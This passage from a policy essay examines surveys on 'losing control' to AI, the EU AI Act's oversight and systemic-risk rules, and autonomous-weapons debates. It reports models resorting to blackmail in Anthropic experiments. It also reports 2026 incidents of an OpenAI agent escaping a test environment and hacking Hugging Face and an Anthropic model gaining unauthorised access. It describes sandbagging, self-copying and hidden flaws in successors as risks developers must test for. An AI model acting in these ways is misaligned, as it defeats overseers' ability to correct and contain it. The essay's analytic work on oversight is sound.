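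Even the favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, although it also made them trust the government more. Adding any of the difficulties raised the sense of lost control by more than a point compared with human officials, and lowered trust. About 45% of people scored above the midpoint for lost control after reading about human officials, compared with 82% after reading about dependency. Support for AI also fell, and between 66% and 71% of those who read about a difficulty wanted the state to use less AI.

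The effect on control was large in all three policy areas. The effect on trust was weaker for welfare, where the texts about dependency and contestability lowered trust by only about 0.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. This may be because trust in the welfare case started lower. Among people who read about human officials, trust was lowest for welfare.

Neither statement about control mentions AI or welfare. One reads, "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government." A description of one office therefore changed what people said about the country, so their concern extended beyond control over a decision towards control over society's course. A smaller pre-test with 301 people gave a similar result. The favourable text about AI does not mention dependence, but it raised readers' agreement that the government "could no longer function effectively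 without relying on AI systems" by about 0.8 points. People can apparently begin to worry about dependence without a campaigner explaining it to them.

There are two reasons for caution. The texts asked people to imagine that their country worked in the way described, so some may have rated the imaginary country instead of the real one. One text also came close to giving people the answer, because it said that "an anonymous machine" really made the most important tax decisions, and people then rated whether "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions that affected their lives.

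The experiment also covered only government use of AI. Wuttke and colleagues did not ask whether AI might escape its developers' control or whether anyone should build superintelligence. Someone who felt that Britain was losing control could, without contradiction, want the tax office to rehire its auditors without wanting any other change.

### What people accept about losing control

Survey researchers often use "loss of control" in the everyday sense. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, lists it among people's main concerns, along with job losses and privacy violations. The review treats existential risk as a separate and less common worry. In one American survey it cites, 34% thought high-level AI might be harmful, and 12% feared a catastrophe.

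An experiment put both meanings under one heading. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes how people see it. They found little or no immediate effect, but they also asked 815 Americans without a computer science background about losing control to AI, before and after reading several pages about it.

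The questions beforehand were mostly about everyday reliance on AI. People rated whether AI can influence opinions, whether humans may rely on it too much for important decisions, and whether more advanced AI may be harder to override. Afterwards they rated whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, whether it may do harm that humans cannot control, and whether humans may eventually be unable to turn it off.

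Agreement was lower afterwards in all four groups that read neutral explanations of AI. Among people who read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, the average score fell from about 3.2 to about 2.5. They probably found the later statements harder to accept, since an article about film suggestions is unlikely to have calmed fears of losing control. Many people who agree that we may rely on AI too much seem less sure that we might be unable to turn it off. The study can't confirm this, because everyone answered the questions in the same order and nobody answered the same ones twice.

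Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, which included excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks and a report of Anthropic's experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. Their average score on control fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, and Hou and colleagues found the evidence for any change inconclusive. But that test compares easier questions with harder ones. The readers of the recommendation texts started from almost the same score and answered the same questions afterwards, and they finished about 0.6 points lower than the Doomsday readers. This suggests that a direct warning made people more willing to believe that humans could lose control, though the researchers report no test of the difference between the two groups.

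The people who read about language models fell in between, with scores about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than before. Their texts explained that nobody fully understands how these models work, which is nearly the same as one of the later statements. People may accept a claim about uncontrollable AI when a text gives them a specific reason to, which a story about an unfair benefit decision doesn't do.

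### Warnings about extinction and concern about present harms

Critics of the 2023 pause letter feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

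Each participant read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, or none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes would matter.

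Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they even made people think AI slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not find that drop again. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

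*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the result to argue that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments are good evidence that someone who hears about extinction risk can still care about a biased hiring tool.

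However, a broad campaign about human control relies on concern spreading in the opposite direction, from the hiring tool to extinction. People keep an old worry when they hear of a new one, but this does not mean that the old worry will lead them to the new one. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, since some participants read only about present harms. Their article charts that group's ratings of existential risk but reports tests only of the existential headlines. The data are public, so another researcher could easily run the missing comparison. It would still be an imperfect test of the phrase, because the headlines were news stories and not appeals to keep humans in control.

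Even if worries do not compete within one person's mind, they may compete in politics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but says that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Everyday concerns could also crowd out catastrophic ones. A survey respondent can express concern about every risk, but a minister who has spent a year on a law about automated decisions may have no time left for a treaty on superintelligence.

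### People who worry about one danger often worry about others

Another test is whether the same people hold both worries. Most voters in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported both a power to override AI and a conditional ban on superintelligence. People who worry about one use of AI also tend to worry about others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans eight questions about situations such as a robot recommending their cancer treatment or an AI-generated call tricking them into giving up their credit card details. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale. Their alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

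But a correlation can arise because some people worry more than others about most things. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", included 43% of people, and "Extreme Alarm" included another 29%. Groups that were more worried about AI also considered hazards on local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious. This doesn't show that a campaign against drunk driving would make people support AI safety. Rafe and colleagues think that both worries reflect people's underlying view of the world.

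Hoes and Gilardi also found, using factor analysis, that people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate dimensions. The two can still be correlated, as height and weight are, but researchers should not measure one worry and assume they have measured the other.

The two worries may also stay separate because they can rest on opposite beliefs about what AI can do. A person may want a human judge because she thinks software would be a bad one, while people who fear superintelligence worry that AI will be better than people at almost everything. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults in spring 2026, 57% thought AI was worse than professionals at judging court cases, and 10% thought it was better. When asked about a decade from now, 52% still expected it to be worse and 13% expected it to be better. For running a business ten years from now, the figures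 were 44% and 14%.

Someone who believes AI is incompetent can object strongly to AI judges and still find superintelligence implausible. A campaign that spent months telling her how often AI gets things wrong might make that belief harder to change. It could avoid this by choosing examples that don't depend on the AI being stupid. A story about an agency that cannot manage without its AI, for example, leads more naturally to the danger of losing control to something capable.

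Many people worry about the misuse of AI rather than about incompetent or superintelligent AI. When YouGov interviewed UK residents about AI, 32% brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes. People who fear scammers want somebody to stop the scammers. They may sign a petition for human control, but human control doesn't by itself prevent fraud, because a scammer who gives AI instructions is a human in control of it.

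Polls taken over several years do not show how one worry affects another either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans have become more concerned about AI in daily life and that worry about job losses is rising. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI attitudes are rare. It tracks two regular YouGov surveys, one on whether workers fear losing their own jobs to automation and one on whether people think robots will ever be more intelligent than humans. If both views became more common at the same time, the surveys would still not show whether the same people had changed their minds or which view came first.

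Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to find out, and none of these studies follows a campaign's supporters in that way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest. It surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the event, about the level of existential risk and how much priority it deserved. But even a large change in the answers would reveal little about a broad campaign. The audience had chosen to attend, both surveys took place at the event, and the speaker did not have to move people from concern about benefit decisions to concern about existential risk.

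### An experiment on what supporters take away

An experiment could test the connection directly by showing people different messages and returning to them months later. Researchers would randomly assign each person one of five texts of similar length:

- an everyday text, about a family whose benefits stop because a caseworker has no time to question a risk score
- a catastrophic text, explaining that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence
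- a combined text with both subjects side by side, as on Team Human's page
- a combined text that also explains how the two might be connected, as Humans in Control does when it trains volunteers
- a text about something unrelated to AI.

The four texts about AI would come from the same fictional campaign and end with the same sentence, "Humans must stay in control of AI." Any difference between the groups' later answers would then come from what they read before that sentence. As in the experiment on protest rights, each text would need several versions.

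A week later, and again after three months, the researchers would ask people what the campaign wanted. People should answer in their own words before they see any list of policies, because a list that included a ban on superintelligence would suggest that answer. Coders who did not know which text each person had read would then sort the answers by whether they were about control over decisions, over systems or over society's course.

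Participants would next read that the government had just given everyone the right to have a person review an automated decision, then say whether this met the campaign's demand. Critics of the broad phrase predict that many readers of the everyday text will say yes. If readers of the combined texts say yes nearly as often, the warning about superintelligence has had little lasting effect on what they think they are supporting.

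Finally, people would rate specific policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has suitable questions, including whether people support government regulation that slows AI development and a ban on AI "that is smarter than humans". That study averages the second answer with support for bans on very large data centres and on sentient AI. The experiment should keep these answers separate, since a person could oppose sentient robots for reasons unrelated to control. It should also ask about a right to human review and an emergency off-switch. Because people tend to approve of every safeguard on a list, they should also have to choose the one policy they would raise in a short meeting with their representative.

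For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for the ban from 69% to 74%, researchers would need about 1,300 people per text. With five texts, and 30% of participants dropping out before the last survey, they would have to start with more than 9,000. They should also decide in advance the smallest difference they would count as useful, because otherwise campaigners disappointed by the result could always ask for a bigger study.

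If the everyday text raised support for the ban after three months, concern about everyday decisions would have carried over on its own. If it raised support only for human review, the two concerns would have stayed separate. If it left support for the ban lower than in the unrelated group, the two concerns would be competing. For a campaign that already intends to mention superintelligence, comparing the catastrophic text with the two combined ones is more useful. It would show whether adding the family's story reduces support for a ban, and whether explaining the connection restores it.

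## Human oversight and loss of control in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers, unlike people who sign a petition, have to specify who must do what to keep humans in control. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does this in two sets of rules. One requires human oversight of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and welfare. The other requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with "systemic risks", and a 2025 code of practice includes loss of control among these. The Act's history can help show whether concern about everyday decisions led to legal rules on catastrophic risk.

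EU officials use the same language for both sets of rules. On 14 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She was talking about the Commission's questions to the developers of advanced models, which are based on one set, but someone who had just lost a benefits claim might think she meant the other, the Act's rules on human oversight.

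### What Article 14 requires

The Act's main provision on human oversight, Article 14, covers only "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. The rest are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including welfare benefits. The Act classifies systems by their use rather than their capability, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable agent that writes a company's software usually is not.

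Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The duty begins with developers because the people who use a system, such as caseworkers, cannot supervise it if it gives them no usable information. The required oversight applies only while a system is in use, so it does not cover what happens in a laboratory.

Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" that arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in ways the developer could reasonably foresee. An AI system that wrongly stops a family's welfare benefits fits this description. A disaster that killed millions would also be a risk to safety, but the paragraph does not mention one.

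Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build safeguards into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
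- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

A caseworker with all these powers would be much better off than one who sees only a risk score. But some of the requirements are weaker than they look. Under the law, she is supposed to be aware of automation bias, but she may know about it and still give in to it. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system. The final text requires them to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, which is more realistic, since nobody fully understands how a large AI model works.

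Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes between a human "in the loop", without whom no decision can be made, and a human "on the loop", who supervises a running system and can step in. Article 14 calls for a human on the loop, whereas the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, most naturally calls for one in the loop because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The paper argues that having a human on the loop may protect people better if an organisation does it well. A clerk who has to approve a thousand files a week may change nothing, but a supervisor with time to investigate could notice that the system has started refusing far more claims.

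The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two officers each wrongly accepted one false match in five, and their judgements were independent, both would accept only one in 25. But they would be looking at the same suggestion from the same system, so they would often make the same mistake. A large exception also lets EU or national law waive the rule, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to somebody's arrest or deportation.

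### The duties of organisations that use AI

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for a benefits office that buys a high-risk system. The office must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the responsible national authority. It must also tell claimants that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

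Article 26 addresses several weaknesses of nominal oversight. A caseworker who needs her manager's permission to disagree arguably lacks the authority it requires, and one with two minutes per file arguably lacks the required support. But the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources and sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, so an office under pressure to save money could argue that two minutes is enough.

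None of this applies yet, so no benefits office has to provide the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

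### Whether human overseers catch errors

When the duties do apply, they may not achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government software and argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require of them. In his view, the policies also do harm, because they create "a false sense of security" that encourages agencies to adopt flawed software and lets them avoid responsibility for the results by saying that a person made the final decision.

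Research by the European Commission supports the first part of this criticism. Its researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The advice came either from a generic system that discriminated or from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. Participants followed the two systems equally often, in about 55% of cases. In its summary of the study, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it.

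This does not necessarily mean the professionals were careless. Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, because there may be a good reason to reject one well-qualified woman. It becomes obvious only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions. An organisation looking for it would do better to have an analyst study a year's results than to tell each recruiter to be more vigilant. The duty under Article 26 to monitor a system could include such a study, but only if the developer's instructions call for one.

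An experiment at the University of Washington found a more direct effect of biased advice. Participants saw five candidates, four of them equally well qualified, and picked three to interview, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They did this first without AI, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that people followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time. One intervention helped, but it reduced the bias by only 13%. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and no real jobs were at stake, so recruiters might behave differently at work.

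Neither experiment tested the arrangements that Article 14 requires, under which overseers should have the power to stop the system and better information about it than the participants probably had. But the Commission's participants already worked in the relevant professions, so job experience is evidently not enough.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a demanding standard under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm rarer and less severe. This includes harm the overseers cause, for instance by overruling good recommendations out of prejudice. A benefits office could apply this standard by having staff review a random half of the system's recommendations, then comparing the number of wrongful refusals in each half. The Act requires no such test. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that even setting a threshold for "effective" is hard, because nobody has established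 what counts as safe enough.

Green proposes instead that institutions carry more of the burden. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the software was introduced. Article 14 does not give people a say at that stage.

These findings are only indirectly relevant to superintelligence. People in the experiments failed to correct software that wasn't deceptive, so an AI that hid its intentions would presumably be harder to oversee. But AI developers don't rely on one person to accept or reject each output. They can use automated monitors, test a model thousands of times and limit what it can access. The experiments show that a human reviewer is a weak safeguard, which is a good reason not to treat Article 14 as an answer to loss of control.

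### How loss of control entered the law

The Act's language of human oversight comes from an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018. Its 2019 guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Recital 27 of the Act credits the group and repeats the requirement (Springlex, 2024).

The guidelines' idea of human oversight was broader than Article 14's. It included "human-in-command", the ability to oversee an AI system's wider effects on the economy and society and to decide when and how to use it. Article 14 kept the power not to use a system in a particular situation but dropped oversight of its wider effects, which narrowed the idea to control over decisions and individual systems.

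The expert group had also considered a limit on AI that nobody could control. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. One was using AI that people could no longer understand and control. By his account, industry representatives and others insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the published guidelines use only the term "critical concerns".

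The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained an Article 14 much like the final one, but no special rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version that would have extended the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to general-purpose systems that people might use for a high-risk purpose. The member states tried to deal with more powerful AI by widening rules meant for uses such as hiring, and their version did not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

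ChatGPT had come out a week earlier, and its success changed the negotiations. The legislators eventually created separate obligations for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that posed systemic risk. In November 2023, while they were still negotiating, the EU and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The legislators reached a political agreement on the Act about five weeks later. The same words appear in its Recital 110, which attributes the concern to "international approaches".

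A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not impose duties. Besides control, this one mentions major accidents, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination and disinformation. Its most severe example is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The list is open-ended, so a larger catastrophe could count, but the recital does not mention human extinction.

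The duties are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces with the relevant definitions. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health, safety or "society as a whole". Article 55 does not mention loss of control, so anyone asking whether developers had to address it would have had to rely on the recital.

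The Code of Practice settled the question in July 2025. The Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting rules on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, later signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web version of the text, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI that improves itself.

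According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination, a present harm, alongside loss of control, but the drafters later moved discrimination to a set of risks that developers only had to consider.

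### What a developer must do about loss of control

The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

If the company does sign, it has to write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks and who is responsible for them. It must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The company must also include an estimate of when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones, so that regulators have some warning.

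The company must then work out how people might lose control of this particular model. It might, for instance, copy itself to an outside server, or insert a hidden flaw while helping to build its successor. The company must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and test the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, because a low score could simply mean that they prompted the model poorly. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

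Next, the company compares the results with limits it set in advance. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. Under the Code, companies "will only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They may have to delay or restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

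Before release, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. After release, the company must monitor the model, report serious incidents, and give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Usually it must also let them see the model's written reasoning, if there is any.

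If regulators strictly interpret the rule about proceeding, it could have much the same effect as a ban. Nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, so a company might be unable to show that the risk was acceptable, and would then have to stop. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that tolerated a 5% chance of losing control could proceed where a more cautious one would not, if it could defend its criteria to the AI Office. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would give companies much less discretion, since it requires broad scientific consensus and public support before anyone builds superintelligence.

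AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code improves on the industry's usual practice by requiring companies to consider particular kinds of risk. Several companies' safety policies already covered some version of loss of control. Companies can rewrite or abandon those policies at any time, but they must comply with Article 55 as long as they sell their models in Europe.

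### Who has to comply and who checks

The table compares the rules for overseeing everyday systems with those for the most powerful models.

| | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk systems, including employers and benefits offices | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
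| What the rules aim to prevent | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm from advanced capabilities, including loss of control |
| Main duty | Enable competent people to understand, override and stop a system | Assess the risks and proceed only if they are acceptable |
| Who enforces the rules | Mainly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| When they apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

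Far fewer companies have to deal with loss of control than with human oversight. The chairs of the Code wrote it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. The rules cover any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to ban new training runs at a tenth of that size, whereas the EU lets companies build models above its threshold but requires them to assess and report on those models.

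Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit because they thought the rules could succeed only with many more highly skilled staff.

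The AI Office nevertheless started quickly. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August and asked those whose models posed systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their advanced models "under control" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

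Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models are an early test of whether the Act covers loss of control in practice. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. One question in the first round was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

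Article 14 would have been little help, because it covers high-risk systems in use and these models were being tested. It is unclear whether the other rules apply, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers think this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may arise from "the development" of a model, and the Code covers the whole period before release.

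If the lawyers are right, this is a serious gap. A company is likely to understand its newest model least, and it has that model for months before selling it. A dangerous model could also escape during a test and never reach the market. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect the trouble to start in this period before sale, when the law would be weakest.

### Whether shared language opened the way

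Supporters of a broad phrase can point out that the concern about everyday decisions came first. By 2023 the EU had a draft AI law and legislators who understood it, so they could add obligations for powerful models without starting again. The two parts also share some vocabulary. The Code lists the level of human oversight as a factor that can contribute to systemic risk, and a model's ability to evade that oversight as a capability developers should look for.

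Having a draft law probably helped, but it does not follow that the phrase did. The Act also covers deepfakes and social scoring, and legislators could have added rules on powerful models to any AI law under negotiation. They grouped those rules under "systemic risk", a term familiar from bank regulation, rather than human control, which was one concern among many.

The order of events also suggests that catastrophic risk entered the Act only when people named it separately. Article 14 had been in the draft for more than two years without leading to any rule on uncontrollable AI, and the attempt to extend the everyday requirements to general-purpose systems did not produce one either. Recital 110 closely matches the wording from an AI safety summit, and experts, including a prominent advocate of stronger limits on AI, then turned a line in the recital into a list of tasks for developers.

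But Metzinger's red line failed in 2019 even though it named the danger clearly. At that time few officials had seen an AI system that could hold a conversation, and by 2023 millions of people were using one. Perhaps no wording would have worked in 2019 and several would have worked in 2023. The history of a single law can't show how much of the difference in outcome came from the wording and how much from the technology.

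California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. It has no equivalent of Article 14, so a legislature can evidently address loss of control without also requiring routine human oversight.

The Act also complicates the prediction that lawmakers will adopt the easiest measure that fits the phrase and forget about catastrophe. Human oversight, the easier idea, has been slower to put into practice in the EU because it affects thousands of organisations and depends on technical standards and authorities in every member state, while the rules on systemic risk affect a few companies and one central office. Loss of control remained in a broad law, and regulators are already asking about it. However, the Act only requires companies to manage that risk, and it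 does not stop anyone from building superintelligence if they can persuade the AI Office that the danger is acceptable.

The Act and the Code do least to protect control over society's course. The Code defines loss of control as people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if every model did what its owner wanted. Developers must consider risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power when listing possible risks, but neither is among the four risks they must always assess. The 2019 guidelines called for people to oversee AI's wider effects on the economy and society, but neither Article 14 nor the Code makes anyone responsible for doing so.

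## Meaningful human control of weapons, an earlier test of the phrase

Since 2014, before the EU had an AI law, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person intervening. Throughout that time, campaigners have asked them to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase that Ekō's petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration now applies to AI in general. This demand has had longer to produce a binding rule than any other open-ended demand for control.

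### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, thought this promise excluded almost nothing. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have somebody who set the limits of its mission. The Ministry of Defence had already written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire "based solely on its own sensors" would be only a small technical step, and it considered this legal if the system properly assessed the laws of war.

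Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control "over individual attacks", and listed the minimum requirements. The people planning an attack must know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular target, and what the weapon will do there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

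*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo from Article 36 to diplomats in November 2013, describes an operator who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. A human is in the loop, but the control is not meaningful. The operator is in much the same position as a caseworker who sees only a risk score. Article 36 also wanted to rule out a weapon that makes several attacks in a row when each one needs fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

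The phrase was hard to oppose. Article 36 expected that no state would argue for releasing a weapon with no human control, and it could cite a survey in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, with active-duty troops the most opposed. Campaigners could also use the phrase to define what they opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A government could also support the phrase without giving up any weapon it already had, which is the usual appeal of strategic ambiguity.

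UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that as more people used the phrase, many left out "over individual attacks", so listeners could take it to mean control over a whole weapon system or some of its functions. An air force that can recall a drone at any time has control over the system, but the drone may still make ten strikes that nobody has considered one by one.

The United States had its own, slightly older wording. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch, even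 if she can do nothing afterwards. The directive doesn't prohibit any category of weapon, though senior officials must approve some before development and again before use.

"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but it allows for very little human involvement where a commander thinks little is needed, whereas "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every attack must meet.

### Giving the phrase some content

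In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof found that the phrase had become the closest thing to a consensus in the debate, but that nobody knew what it meant in practice. She linked its appeal to this vagueness, which allowed people with different aims to support it. She worried that a careless definition might weaken existing protections. For instance, requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths if a tired operator made more mistakes than the machine. She proposed using existing humanitarian law as a minimum standard. However the phrase was defined, it could not permit attacks that failed to distinguish soldiers from civilians, caused excessive civilian harm or ignored feasible precautions.

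This gives the phrase a minimum meaning, but existing law already requires that minimum. A government that opposes a new treaty could accept Crootof's minimum, add nothing to it, and conclude that no treaty is necessary.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility and sets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for what it does.

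Sensor-fused weapons, which Article 36 described to diplomats in 2013, show how the conditions work. Armies fire these weapons, such as the SMArt 155, over an area that a commander has chosen. The sensors then search for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. After launch, the commander cannot choose which object it strikes.

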